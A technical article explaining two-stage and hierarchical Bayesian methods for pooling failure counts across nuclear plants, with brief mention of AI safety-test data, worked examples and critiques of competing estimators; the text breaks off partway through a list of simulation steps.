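# Two-stage and hierarchical Bayes for pooling failure data across plants and AI models

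## Failure counts from several units and what it means to pool them

Two-stage and hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate how often something fails when its own record is too short to give a reliable estimate. The analyst treats the failure rate of one nuclear plant or pump as a draw from a population of rates, uses the records of similar plants or pumps to learn about that population, and combines this information with the record of the unit of interest. A unit is one member of the population, such as a plant, a pump, a clinical trial, an AI model or the company that develops it.

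The methods were developed in probabilistic risk assessment, the analysis of how often accidents happen in an engineered system and with what consequences (Kelly and Smith, 2011, *Bayesian Inference for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). Much of the equipment in such a system is very reliable, so failures are scarce. *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) gives a typical data set of 23 records of loss of offsite power, in which a nuclear plant loses its supply from the outside grid. Each record covers between 4 and 26 years. Eight contain no events and another eight contain one. Dividing events by years gives a rate of zero for the records with no events, and a risk model that used this rate would rule out every accident that begins with a loss of power. The analyst needs a rate above zero and a range around it, because the final estimate of risk has to include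 the uncertainty in the rate. Stan Kaplan's two-stage procedure of 1983 was probably the field's earliest solution.

People who evaluate AI models face a similar problem. A safety test may find no failures, or one, in a few dozen runs of each of several models, which is too little data to estimate each model's failure rate separately. It is harder to tell whether AI models resemble one another in the way that pooling requires than it is for pumps.

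### Poisson, binomial and gamma

The exposure of a unit is the operating time, or the number of demands or test runs, over which someone counted its failures. If a unit fails at a constant rate λ per hour, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, then the number of failures x in T hours follows a Poisson distribution:

P(x | λ, T) = (λT)^x e^(−λT) / x!

The mean and variance of the failure count both equal λT. Analysts usually treat the exposure T as a fixed number. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) justify this in *Two-stage Bayesian models* by arguing that observers can normally record T with certainty.

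A record with no failures is only limited evidence of a low failure rate. A plant with a true rate of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour will have 1.5 failures on average in 24,000 hours, a little under three years of operation. Its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. At double that rate, the chance is still 5%.

Some equipment has no running clock. A standby generator either starts when an operator calls on it or fails to, and the natural exposure is the number of attempts. If each of n attempts fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

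P(x | p, n) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

*Bayesian Reliability* (Hamada, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of the first launches of new rockets by new companies between 1980 and 2002, with 8 failures in 11 attempts. Runs of an AI model on a test can be treated the same way, although repeated runs on one task are often not independent. When p is small and n is large, the binomial and the Poisson give almost the same answers, with np in place of λT.

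Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believes about the rate before seeing the unit's data, and turns it into a posterior distribution by multiplying it by the probability of the data at each possible rate. For Poisson counts the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b and its variance a/b². Multiply this by the Poisson probability and keep only the factors that contain λ:

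λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^x e^(−λT) = λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

The product is again a gamma distribution, with (a, b) replaced by (a + x, b + T). We can therefore read the prior as an imaginary earlier record of a failures in b hours, to which the analyst adds the real record. The posterior mean, (a + x)/(b + T), is a weighted average of the prior mean a/b and the raw rate x/T, with weight b/(b + T) on the prior mean.

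The beta distribution serves the same purpose for binomial data, and Martz and Waller pair the two for pass-or-fail tests in *Handbook of Bayesian Reliability Estimation Methods*. After x failures in n tests, a beta prior with parameters (α, β) becomes a beta posterior with parameters (α + x, β + n − x). Setting α and β to one half is a common choice when the prior should contribute little, and it gives a posterior mean of (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). For zero failures in 20 runs, this mean is 0.024, whereas x/n would give 0.

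### Twelve German plants, treated three ways

The ZEDB project is the main German effort to collect reliability data from nuclear facilities, and its analysts use a two-stage Bayesian model. Bunea and colleagues wrote their own implementation of that model to check the project's software. Their first test case has twelve plants with 24,000 hours of observation each, and the failure counts are 7, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0.

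Full pooling treats the twelve plants as one. Together they had 18 failures in 288,000 hours, a rate of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With so many hours, the 90% range is fairly narrow, from 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. But every plant gets this same estimate, even though one had seven failures and five had none.

The counts themselves give reason to doubt a common rate. Under a single Poisson rate the variance of the counts should be close to their mean. The mean is 1.5 and the sample variance is 4.09. On the usual chi-square approximation, twelve plants with one shared rate would produce a spread this large about twice in a thousand tries. Statisticians call such an excess overdispersion, and the natural explanation is that the plants' true rates differ. If they do, the variance of the counts has two parts:

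variance of x = T × (mean of λ) + T² × (variance of λ)

Chance accounts for 1.5 of the 4.09, and differences between plants account for the remaining 2.59. One way to fit the population is to match a gamma distribution to the mean and this excess.

Almost all the evidence that failure rates differ between plants comes from the one plant with seven failures. The other eleven counts have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.2, which is consistent with a single Poisson rate. The plant with seven failures may have a true rate several times higher than the others'. Or one badly repaired defect may have kept recurring, in which case the failures were not independent and the Poisson model is wrong for that plant. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right from the counts alone, but the maintenance log might help.

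At the other extreme, no pooling estimates each plant's failure rate from its own record alone. A weak prior keeps the estimates above zero. Kelly and Atwood use the Jeffreys prior for this purpose when they compare their 23 sources. For Poisson data, that prior is equivalent to half a failure in zero hours (a = 0.5, b = 0). For a German plant with no failures, it gives a 90% range from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of about a thousand, which is too wide for planning maintenance. The raw rates also overstate the differences between plants, since part of their spread is due to chance.

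Partial pooling estimates each plant's rate from both its own count and the population. This example describes the population with a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 16,000 hours. Its mean is the pooled rate, 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but a is a round number chosen for illustration, not a fitted value. The distribution for a plant with x failures is then gamma with parameters 1 + x and 40,000 hours. The table compares the results for three of the counts, in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour, with 90% ranges in brackets.

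| Failures in 24,000 h | Raw rate | No pooling, range only | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.008 to 8.0) | 6.25 (4.2 to 9.1) | 2.5 (0.13 to 7.5) |
| 1 | 4.2 | (0.7 to 16) | 6.25 (4.2 to 9.1) | 5.0 (0.9 to 12) |
| 7 | 29 | (15 to 52) | 6.25 (4.2 to 9.1) | 20 (10 to 33) |

Each estimate shifts from the raw rate towards the centre of the population, which is called shrinkage. The weight on the population is 16,000/40,000, or 40%, for every plant here because all twelve have the same exposure. With unequal exposures, the weight would vary. Another of the benchmark sets includes a plant with only 2,000 hours, for which the weight would be 89% under the same prior. The estimate for a plant with half a million hours would hardly differ from its raw rate.

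The partial-pooling column depends on the population distribution the analyst chose. A narrower gamma distribution would pull the estimate for the plant with seven failures further down, and a wider one would leave it close to the unpooled estimate. This matters for safety because if that plant is worse than its peers, shrinkage makes it look better than it is. When the population distribution is about right, partial pooling gives estimates that are closer to the truth on average across the units, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for the particular plant someone is worried about.

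### A population of rates is different from doubt about one rate

The population variability distribution describes how true failure rates vary from unit to unit. Risk analysts usually give it a standard form such as a gamma or a lognormal (in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve). Its parameters, which set its centre and spread, are called hyperparameters (a and b in the illustration above).

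This is different from the uncertainty about a single plant's rate, though the two are easily confused because both are distributions over λ and, with a gamma prior, have the same formula. Suppose the twelve plants ran a hundred times longer and the worst of them kept failing at the same pace, with 700 failures in 2.4 million hours. An engineer would then know its rate to within a few per cent, but the plants would still differ from one another however long they ran. Even if the engineer knew all twelve rates exactly, they would still be twelve draws from the population, which give only a rough idea of its spread.

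The loss-of-power data show how much the distinction matters. Pooled, the 23 sources have 29 events in about 332 years, or 0.09 per year, and a 90% range for a single common rate would be 0.06 to 0.12. When Kelly and Atwood fit a gamma population to the same data, its mean is also 0.09 per year, but the 90% range for an individual source's rate is 0.02 to 0.20. Kelly and Atwood consider this little variability. Even so, an analyst who used the common-rate range for a plant not on the list would greatly overstate how precisely that plant's rate is known.

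Variation within a single plant can also be much larger than this. Hamada and colleagues reprint pump failures from ten systems at Farley 1, an American reactor. One system had 5 failures in 94,320 hours and another had 22 in 10,480 hours, so their raw rates differ by a factor of 40. Chance cannot explain a difference this large with these counts. A single pooled rate would describe neither system, and it is unclear whether both belong to one population.

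### Exchangeability

The usual justification for treating the twelve rates as draws from one population is a judgement that the plants are exchangeable. Units are exchangeable if shuffling their names would leave the joint probability distribution for their rates unchanged. Bunea and colleagues list only a count and an exposure for each plant, with no name, age or reactor type. Anyone working from that list alone has no reason to expect a higher rate from the third plant than from the ninth. Exchangeability therefore depends on what the analyst knows, and two analysts with different knowledge can disagree about it without either being wrong.

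The judgement of exchangeability applies to the failure rates before anyone looks at the counts. It requires only that the analyst could not have said beforehand which plant would turn out badly. The plant with seven failures is consistent with this judgement, because exchangeable rates can differ by any amount. The rates can still be exchangeable when the plants have unequal exposures, although the counts are not, because a plant with ten times the hours should have more failures.

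Pooling treats the plants' failure rates as exchangeable but not independent. If the rates were independent, records from eleven plants would be worthless for estimating the twelfth. They help because they provide information about the population, which in turn informs the estimate for the twelfth plant. Bunea and colleagues note that once an analyst knows the hyperparameters with certainty, the other plants' counts no longer affect the estimate for the plant of interest. The units are therefore linked through uncertainty about the population. Bunea and colleagues make a related criticism of a rival model by E. Hofer, which on their reading assumes at one step that the rates are independent outright and at another that they are independent only given the hyperparameters. Together, these assumptions would make the rates independent of the hyperparameters, and a two-stage model would then have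 no purpose.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti connects the judgement of exchangeability to the hierarchical Bayesian model. He proved it for yes-or-no events, and later mathematicians extended it to quantities such as rates. Suppose the analyst considers the units exchangeable and would still do so however many more were added. Then the joint distribution of their rates can be represented in two stages, with a population distribution drawn at random first and the rates then drawn independently from it. A hierarchical Bayesian model has this same structure. The theorem does not determine the shape of the population distribution or the probabilities used in the first draw, so an analyst who chooses a gamma distribution is making an additional assumption that exchangeability does not justify.

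The condition "however many more" is necessary because the theorem can fail for a finite list. Suppose two plants bought their pumps from two batches, exactly one of which was defective, and nobody knows which plant got it. The plants are exchangeable, but evidence that one plant's pumps are defective is evidence that the other's are not. A two-step lottery can't produce this pattern, because under it the rates of two units cannot be negatively correlated. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the lottery is still a good approximation when the units at hand are a small part of a much longer exchangeable list. A national reactor fleet is not a long list, but the problem is usually minor for failure rates because the number of bad plants is rarely fixed in advance.

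A more common difficulty is that the analyst knows something about the units. If six of the twelve plants were of an older design, and engineers expected older designs to fail more often, the labels would carry information about failure rates. The twelve plants would then no longer be exchangeable, though those of the same design might be. Units are conditionally exchangeable when they are exchangeable after accounting for stated characteristics, such as design and age for plants, or capability and developer for AI models. In practice, the analyst either models a separate population for each group or uses a regression, in which the centre of the population shifts with the characteristics and only the remaining differences are treated as random.

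Splitting units by more characteristics makes it easier to defend the judgement that those in each group can be pooled, but it leaves fewer units in each group to learn from. Twelve plants split by design, age and operator could end up in twelve groups of one, leaving nothing to pool.

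## Kaplan's two-stage procedure, step by step

The partial-pooling estimates for the German plants assumed a gamma population with round-number parameters. In a real study, the analyst has to learn the population from the plants' records, and a dozen short records leave considerable doubt about it. Stan Kaplan's procedure includes that doubt in the estimate for the plant of interest. In *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983), he used Bayes' theorem twice, first to develop a "generic" distribution and then to specialise it to one machine or system.

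The second update was already in use. Three years earlier, *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) had based generic distributions on the literature and updated them with a plant's own failures. The width of each generic distribution depended on how the analyst read the published figures. Kaplan's first stage instead calculates the generic distribution from other plants' failure counts.

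In 2005 Bunea and colleagues described two-stage models as standard practice, citing the German ZEDB project and the Swedish T-Book, a handbook of reliability data for components in Nordic nuclear plants. The T-Book's model, by Kurt Pörn, uses a gamma population distribution, whereas ZEDB uses Kaplan's combination of a lognormal population distribution and Poisson counts.

### The two updates

A lognormal population has two hyperparameters, the mean μ and the between-unit standard deviation τ of the logarithm of the rate. The median plant has a rate of e^μ, and 90% of plants have rates within a factor of e^(1.645τ) of that median. With τ = 1, the factor is about 5.

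The calculation is easiest to follow with a finite grid of candidate values for μ and τ. Plant 0 is the plant of interest.

1. List the candidate pairs (μ, τ) and give each a starting weight. These weights are the hyperprior.
2. For each candidate population, find the probability of the count at each of the other plants. Nobody knows a plant's true rate, so this means averaging the Poisson probability over all the rates in the candidate population.
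3. Multiply these probabilities together across the other plants, multiply the result by the candidate's starting weight, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. The new weights are the hyperposterior.
4. Average the candidate populations using the new weights. The result is the generic distribution.
5. Multiply the generic distribution by the Poisson probability of plant 0's own count at each possible rate, and rescale. The result is the posterior distribution for plant 0.

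Steps 1 to 4 make up the first stage and step 5 the second. The generic distribution reflects both the real differences between plants and the analyst's uncertainty about how large those differences are. It is also the predictive distribution for a new unit, since it describes what the analyst should believe about a plant from the same population before that plant has run.

The grid is only a numerical way to approximate integrals over μ and τ, and the weighted sums approach those integrals as the grid becomes finer. Step 2 also requires numerical integration if the population is lognormal, but it has a formula if the population is gamma.

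### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a component can have only two failure rates, a low one of 0.1 per year and a high one of 1 per year. The analyst considers two candidate populations, one in which 10% of plants have the high rate and one in which 50% do. Each candidate starts with a weight of one half, so before any data the chance that a plant has the high rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

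Three other plants have each run for a year, with 0, 0 and 2 failures. The probability of no failures in a year is e^(−0.1) = 0.905 for a plant with the low rate and e^(−1) = 0.368 for a plant with the high rate. The probability of two failures is 0.0045 at the low rate and 0.184 at the high rate. Under the first candidate, the probability of a year with no failures is 0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.851. The table gives the rest of the first stage.

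| Candidate population | Starting weight | Probability of 0 failures | Probability of 2 failures | Probability of 0, 0 and 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% low | 0.50 | 0.851 | 0.0225 | 0.0163 | 0.30 |
| 50% low | 0.50 | 0.636 | 0.0942 | 0.0382 | 0.70 |

The plant with two failures accounts for the shift, because its record is about four times as probable under the second candidate. Each clean record is slightly more probable under the first. The generic chance of the high rate is now 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.38.

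Plant 0 has also run for a year and had no failures. The second stage multiplies 0.38 by 0.368 and the remaining 0.62 by 0.905, which gives 0.140 and 0.561. Dividing 0.140 by the sum of the two gives a 0.20 chance that plant 0 has the high rate. Its expected rate is therefore 0.28 failures per year, compared with a raw rate of zero and a rate of 0.5 if all four records were fully pooled.

### Why the two stages give the right posterior

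The procedure follows from a model in which the population determines the rates and each rate determines a count. Bunea and colleagues state two conditional independence assumptions behind this model. Here q denotes the hyperparameters, λᵢ the rate at plant i, and xᵢ the count at that plant.

CI.1: given q, the rate λᵢ is independent of the rates and counts at all the other plants.

CI.2: given λᵢ, the count xᵢ is independent of q and of the rates and counts at all the other plants.

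Either assumption can fail. CI.1 fails if two plants share a maintenance contractor whose work affects both their rates, because one rate then carries information about the other even when the analyst knows the population. A storm that cuts power to two neighbouring plants on the same night violates CI.2, because their counts are then related even when the analyst knows both rates.

Exposures are fixed and can be left out of the notation. Bayes' theorem gives

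P(λ₀ | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(x₀ | λ₀, x₁, …, xₙ) × P(λ₀ | x₁, …, xₙ)

By CI.2 the first factor is simply P(x₀ | λ₀), the Poisson probability of plant 0's own count. The second factor is the generic distribution. To find it, average over the hyperparameters and use CI.1 to drop the other plants' counts once q is given:

P(λ₀ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(λ₀ | q) P(q | x₁, …, xₙ) dq

The hyperposterior in this integral comes from another application of Bayes' theorem. Given q, the two assumptions together make the other plants' counts independent of one another, so their probabilities multiply:

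P(q | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(q) × ∏ ∫ P(xᵢ | λᵢ) P(λᵢ | q) dλᵢ, with the product over i = 1, …, n

Substituting these expressions into the first line gives the standard posterior:

P(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) ∝ P(x₀ | λ₀) ∫ P(λ₀ | q) [∏ ∫ P(xᵢ | λᵢ) P(λᵢ | q) dλᵢ] P(q) dq

The inner integrals are step 2, the product of these integrals and P(q) is step 3, the outer integral is step 4, and the factor P(x₀ | λ₀) is step 5. Bunea (2003), in *Mathematical Models for Reliability Data*, derives the same expression at greater length and notes that if a proposed posterior does not have this form, at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

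### Using the plant's own record once

The product in the standard posterior starts at plant 1, so the first stage doesn't use plant 0's count. This loses no information, even though plant 0 belongs to the population too. An analyst would get the same answer by using all the records to weight the candidate populations, updating plant 0's rate separately within each population, and then averaging.

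In the example, adding plant 0's clean year to the other three records changes the weights from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.36 and 0.64. The clean year also lowers plant 0's chance of having the high rate, from 0.10 to 0.043 within the first candidate population and from 0.50 to 0.29 within the second. The weighted average is 0.36 × 0.043 + 0.64 × 0.29 = 0.20, as before.

Plant 0's count enters this second calculation in two places, but it isn't counted twice. Adding x₀ to the hyperposterior multiplies each candidate's weight by P(x₀ | q), and updating λ₀ within a candidate divides by the same quantity:

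P(λ₀ | x₀, q) = P(x₀ | λ₀) P(λ₀ | q) / P(x₀ | q)

The two factors cancel. But if the analyst includes plant 0 in the first stage, averages the candidates into a single generic distribution, and then updates that distribution with plant 0's record again, the factor P(x₀ | q) wrongly remains in the result. In the example, this error would change the generic chance of the high rate from 0.38 to 0.35 and the final chance from 0.20 to 0.18.

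The error here is small, and it shrinks as the number of other plants grows. It makes a plant with a clean record look somewhat safer than the data justify and a plant with a bad record look somewhat worse. Bunea and his co-authors make this criticism of most empirical Bayes methods, which fit the population once and then treat it as known. Bunea suspects that double use helps explain why one such method, Jussi Vaurio's 1987 estimator, gives low estimates for a plant with few failures among plants with many.

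Published generic distributions can lead to the same mistake. If a plant supplied data to a handbook and the plant's analysts then update the handbook's distribution with those data, they count those data twice. They can avoid this by updating only with operating experience from after the handbook's cut-off date, or by repeating the first stage without their plant. Repeating the first stage this way gives each plant a slightly different generic distribution.

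### How much the other plants can contribute

Once the analyst knows the population, the other plants' records no longer affect the estimate for plant 0. The hyperprior then puts all its weight on one value q₀, and the standard posterior formula reduces to P(x₀ | λ₀) P(λ₀ | q₀). If the analyst in the example knew that exactly half of all plants had the high rate, plant 0's clean year would lower its chance of having the high rate from 0.50 to 0.29, whether the other three plants had no failures between them or twenty. For the same reason, each additional plant tends to add less information about plant 0 as the analyst learns more about the population.

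Observing the same few plants for longer never removes the influence of the hyperprior, because even if we knew λ₁ to λₙ exactly, we would have only n draws from the population.

Suppose the three other plants in the example have run for centuries, so the analyst knows that two have the low rate and one has the high rate. This pattern has probability 0.081 under the first candidate population (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 0.125 under the second. With equal starting weights, the generic chance of the high rate is 0.34. An analyst who started with 90% of the weight on the first candidate would get 0.16. One who started with 90% on the second would get 0.47, about three times as much, even though both know the three plants' rates exactly.

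More plants would bring the two analysts' answers closer together. With thirty plants in the same proportion, twenty low and ten high, their answers would be 0.46 and 0.50. But both analysts would be moving towards the closer of two wrong candidates, because a third of the plants have the high rate and neither candidate population has that proportion. The choice of populations to put on the grid is part of the hyperprior, and no amount of data can give weight to a population that the analyst left out.

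Bunea gives a rough calculation for a gamma population with one unknown hyperparameter. If the hyperprior carries about as much information as one plant, knowing the failure rates of n plants exactly reduces the hyperparameter's variance by a factor of about n + 1, and its uncertainty range by the square root of that factor. With ten plants, the range is only about 3.3 times narrower. Bunea concludes that an analyst must be able to defend the hyperprior, because observations from a fixed set of plants will never outweigh it.

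This applies to what the analyst can learn from the other plants, but a long record at plant 0 eventually outweighs both the hyperprior and the other plants. *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (Bunea, Cooke and colleagues, 2003) shows this with a variant in which the population is a histogram whose bar heights are uncertain. The paper combines a plant 0 that had no failures with four plants that had rates between 0.005 and 0.025 per hour. The other plants' data raised plant 0's expected rate by 18% when it had run for 100 hours, by about 5% after 1,000 hours, and by practically nothing after 10,000 hours. The hyperprior therefore has the most influence on plants with short records, which are the plants that need the method.

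### Hofer's objection to the standard formula

In *On the Solution Approach for Bayesian Modeling of Initiating Event Frequencies* (1997), Eduard Hofer and his co-authors disputed whether the standard calculation gives plant-specific answers. They accepted the idea of a population of rates but objected to the order in which analysts solved the integrals. With the usual order, they reported, the result seemed to move close to what one would get by assuming a single common rate for all plants. When they reversed the order and integrated over the individual plants' rates by Monte Carlo simulation, they quickly obtained a plant-specific distribution. Two of Hofer's co-authors, Stephen Hora and Ronald Iman, had developed the gamma version of the model that Hofer criticised.

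Bunea answers with a theorem from calculus. If a function is never negative, like a product of probability densities, and integrating in one order gives a finite answer, the other order gives the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover infinite integrals, and an infinite integral probably explains what Hofer and his co-authors saw. Hora and Iman used a hyperprior whose total weight is infinite. With a gamma population, the total remains infinite after the data are included, and the divergence comes from populations with almost no spread, where all plants have nearly the same rate. The further a computer program extends its range of hyperparameters in that direction, the closer its answer gets to the common rate. If this is the cause, changing the order of integration doesn't solve the problem, and the analyst needs a different hyperprior.

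Hofer later attributed the fault to a "wrong chance mechanism" behind the two-stage model. His alternative is hard to assess because, according to Bunea, he did not state his independence assumptions or derive his posterior from a joint distribution. Bunea therefore had to reconstruct the formula and describes his version as an uncertain conjecture.

In this reconstruction, the analyst first imagines having observed the other plants' true rates and updates the hyperparameters accordingly:

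P(q | λ₁, …, λₙ) = P(q) ∏ P(λᵢ | q) / P(λ₁, …, λₙ)

The analyst has observed only counts, not rates, and so averages this expression over the possible rates. The weight on each set of rates is the probability of the counts at those rates, multiplied by the prior probability of the rates, P(λ₁, …, λₙ). This prior now appears as both a divisor and a multiplier. If it has the same value in both places, it cancels, leaving the standard formula that Hofer rejects.

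Hofer, however, sets the multiplier to a constant, which treats the rates as independent outright. If the divisor comes from the population model, the multiplier and divisor no longer cancel, and the formula contains the conflict mentioned earlier between outright independence and independence given q. Bunea proves the conflict by comparing two expressions for the same joint probability. For two plants with the same rate λ, the joint probability is the average over q of P(λ | q)² under independence given q, but the square of the average of P(λ | q) under outright independence. These are equal only if P(λ | q) is the same for every q.

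In the worked example, suppose the analyst mixes the assumptions by treating both rates as equally likely at each plant, independently of the other plants, and then following the reconstructed formula. The weights on the two candidate populations become 0.24 and 0.76, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 under the standard formula, and Plant 0's final chance of having the high rate rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The flat prior does not use the other plants' data to inform each plant's rate, so more of the chance variation in the counts is treated as real variation between plants. This favours the candidate population with the wider spread.

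Bunea's argument against the formula he reconstructed is convincing, but it does not establish that Hofer intended that formula, and Bunea himself recommends postponing further discussion until someone derives Hofer's model from stated assumptions. The practical difference may also be modest. Hofer co-authored the report that contains ZEDB's lognormal results, and Bunea's independent program, which uses the standard formula, gives similar results for the twelve German plants. His median for the plant of interest is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the published median is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. On a benchmark with only three plants, the medians are again similar, but the published 5th percentile is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, less than half of Bunea's 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Bunea attributes such differences to numerical choices, including step sizes and the range of hyperparameters each program covers.

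## Fitting the population once or averaging over it

Kaplan's procedure keeps every candidate population and weights each one by how well it fits the records. A method that needs less computation picks the single best-fitting population and treats it as known. Statisticians call this parametric empirical Bayes. It is "parametric" because the population has a standard shape and "empirical" because the prior is estimated from the data. With a gamma population, analysts search for two parameters instead of integrating. Analysts working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have used the method widely, according to Kelly and Atwood.

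### Two ways to fit a gamma population

The simplest fit matches moments. The analyst works back from the mean and variance of the true rates to the two hyperparameters:

a = mean² / variance,  b = mean / variance

For the twelve German plants, the mean count is 1.5 and the variance left after subtracting chance variation is 2.59. The shape a is 1.5²/2.59, or 0.87, and b is 24,000 × 1.5/2.59, or about 13,900 hours. Updating each plant as if these values were certain gives 0.87/37,900, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, for a plant with no failures. The plant with seven failures gets 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with a raw rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The population mean has a weight of 37% in each estimate.

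The second way is to choose the hyperparameters that make the observed counts most probable. For a plant with x failures in T hours, averaging the Poisson probability over a gamma population gives

P(x | a, b) = [Γ(a + x) / (Γ(a) x!)] × [b/(b + T)]^a × [T/(b + T)]^x

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The product of these probabilities over all the plants is the marginal likelihood, and a computer searches for its maximum. This method handles unequal exposures without further adjustment. For their 23 records of lost offsite power, Kelly and Atwood get a shape of 2.1 and a rate of 23 years.

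For the German plants, the marginal likelihood peaks at a shape of 0.96 and a rate of 15,300 hours, close to the moment fit. The estimates hardly change, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a plant with no failures and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for one with seven. Bunea and colleagues state that the marginal likelihood has no maximum, only a ridge along which a and b rise together, but their plot stops at b = 5,000 hours, well short of the peak.

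The ridge is real, and it shows that twelve plants provide little information about the spread. With the mean held at its fitted value, the usual 95% likelihood-ratio test accepts any shape between about 0.23 and 10.5. The estimate for the plant with seven failures is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ at a shape of 0.23 and 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ at 10.5. Empirical Bayes gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and does not show this range.

### Vaurio's shifted variance

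Moment fitting can break down. If the counts vary no more than chance would produce, the leftover variance is zero or negative, and no gamma distribution matches it. Vaurio (1987), in *On Analytic Empirical Bayes Estimation of Failure Rates*, proposed a moment method that avoids this and agrees with classical confidence limits. For n + 1 plants with equal exposure T, let m be the mean of the raw rates and s² their sample variance. Vaurio then uses

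V = s² + m/(nT),  a = m²/V,  b = m/V

The ordinary fit subtracts chance variation from s², whereas Vaurio adds a small term, so V is positive as long as at least one plant has had a failure. If six plants each have five failures in 10,000 hours, s² is zero and the formulas give a = 25 and b = 50,000 hours. This prior is equivalent to a record of 25 failures in 50,000 hours, so when the plants agree, the fitted population is narrow but does not shrink to a single point.

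Bunea and colleagues praise the estimator's simplicity and point out that it approaches a plant's true rate as the plant's record grows. But they also note that it gives no estimate if no plant has had a failure, because m and V are then both zero, or if there are only two plants.

They argue that Vaurio's method gives low estimates for a plant with no failures when the other plants have worse records, based on a comparison in which five plants each have five failures in 10,000 hours and the plant of interest has none. They report an expected rate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour from Vaurio's method and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ from their own histogram-based two-stage model.

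The Vaurio figure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ is doubtful. With the ordinary sample variance, his formulas give 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the two-stage result. Getting 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ requires a variance six times as large. There are six plants, so a missing division by the number of plants would explain it. The same factor reproduces the published result for the reverse case, in which only the plant of interest has failures. However, the paper's Vaurio results for the twelve German plants match those from the ordinary variance to within 2% if the plant of interest had two failures. The comparison probably reflects a calculation error, so it is weak evidence that the estimator is optimistic.

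The six counts in the example have a mean of 4.17 and, by coincidence, a sample variance of 4.17, so the ordinary moment fit gives a spread of exactly zero. Every plant then gets the pooled rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, including the one with no failures. Maximum likelihood gives the same result. The choice of fitting rule can therefore more than double the empirical Bayes estimate for the plant with no failures.

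### Leaving the plant of interest out of the fit

Leaving the plant of interest out of the fit avoids the double use of data that Bunea and colleagues criticise, but it can make the estimate worse. Without the plant that had seven failures, the German counts vary little more than they would by chance, and a moment fit to the other eleven plants gives a shape of 5 and a rate of 120,000 hours. Updating with seven failures in 24,000 hours gives 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, well under half the estimate from the fit to all twelve.

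Kaplan's first stage also leaves out the plant of interest, but it doesn't have this problem because it keeps some weight on populations with a wide spread. Seven failures at one plant then make those populations much more credible, whereas a single fit to the other eleven plants has already discarded them.

### The variance that a single fit leaves out

The law of total variance separates the uncertainty about plant 0's rate into two parts. With q for the hyperparameters and x for all the plants' counts,

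Var(λ₀ | x) = E[Var(λ₀ | x, q)] + Var(E[λ₀ | x, q])

where the outer mean and variance are taken over the hyperposterior. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the population, averaged over the possible populations. The second measures how much the estimate for plant 0 moves from one plausible population to another. Empirical Bayes calculates the first term at the fitted value q̂ alone and omits the second.

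Robert Kass and Duane Steffey published a correction in 1989 that approximates the missing term:

Var(λ₀ | x) ≈ Var(λ₀ | x, q̂) + Σⱼ Σₖ gⱼ gₖ Sⱼₖ

Here gⱼ is the slope of plant 0's estimate with respect to hyperparameter j. The matrix S holds the hyperparameters' approximate variances and covariances, which the analyst gets from the curvature of the log marginal likelihood at its peak. A flatter peak gives larger variances, which make the correction larger.

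The table applies the correction to the maximum-likelihood fit for the German plants. Estimates and standard deviations are in units of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Failures in 24,000 h | Estimate | Standard deviation, population treated as known | Standard deviation, corrected | Share of variance due to the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7% |
| 7 | 20 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 35% |

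The correction is small for a plant near the centre of the population, because its estimate is nearly the same whatever the spread. It is largest for the plant with seven failures, because its shrinkage depends heavily on the fitted spread.

The correction leaves the estimates themselves unchanged and treats the slopes as constant over the range of plausible hyperparameters, which they are not with twelve plants. Across the shapes that pass the likelihood-ratio test, the estimate for the worst plant could fall by 11 units but rise by only 6, so its average over those shapes could well be below 20. The correction also improves the prediction for a plant with no record very little, because it accounts only for changes in the mean, and uncertainty about the spread changes the prediction's width rather than its mean.

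### Averaging by simulation

Hierarchical Bayes gives the hyperparameters their own distribution and averages over it, so it includes both terms. Kaplan's two-stage procedure does this with a grid. A grid works for two hyperparameters but becomes unmanageable with many, because each new one multiplies the number of grid points. Analysts now mostly use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random values from a distribution without calculating its normalising integral. Each draw depends on the one before, and in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

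For a gamma population and Poisson counts, one version works as follows.

1. Choose starting values for a and b.
2. Draw a rate for each plant from its gamma distribution with parameters a + xᵢ and b + Tᵢ.
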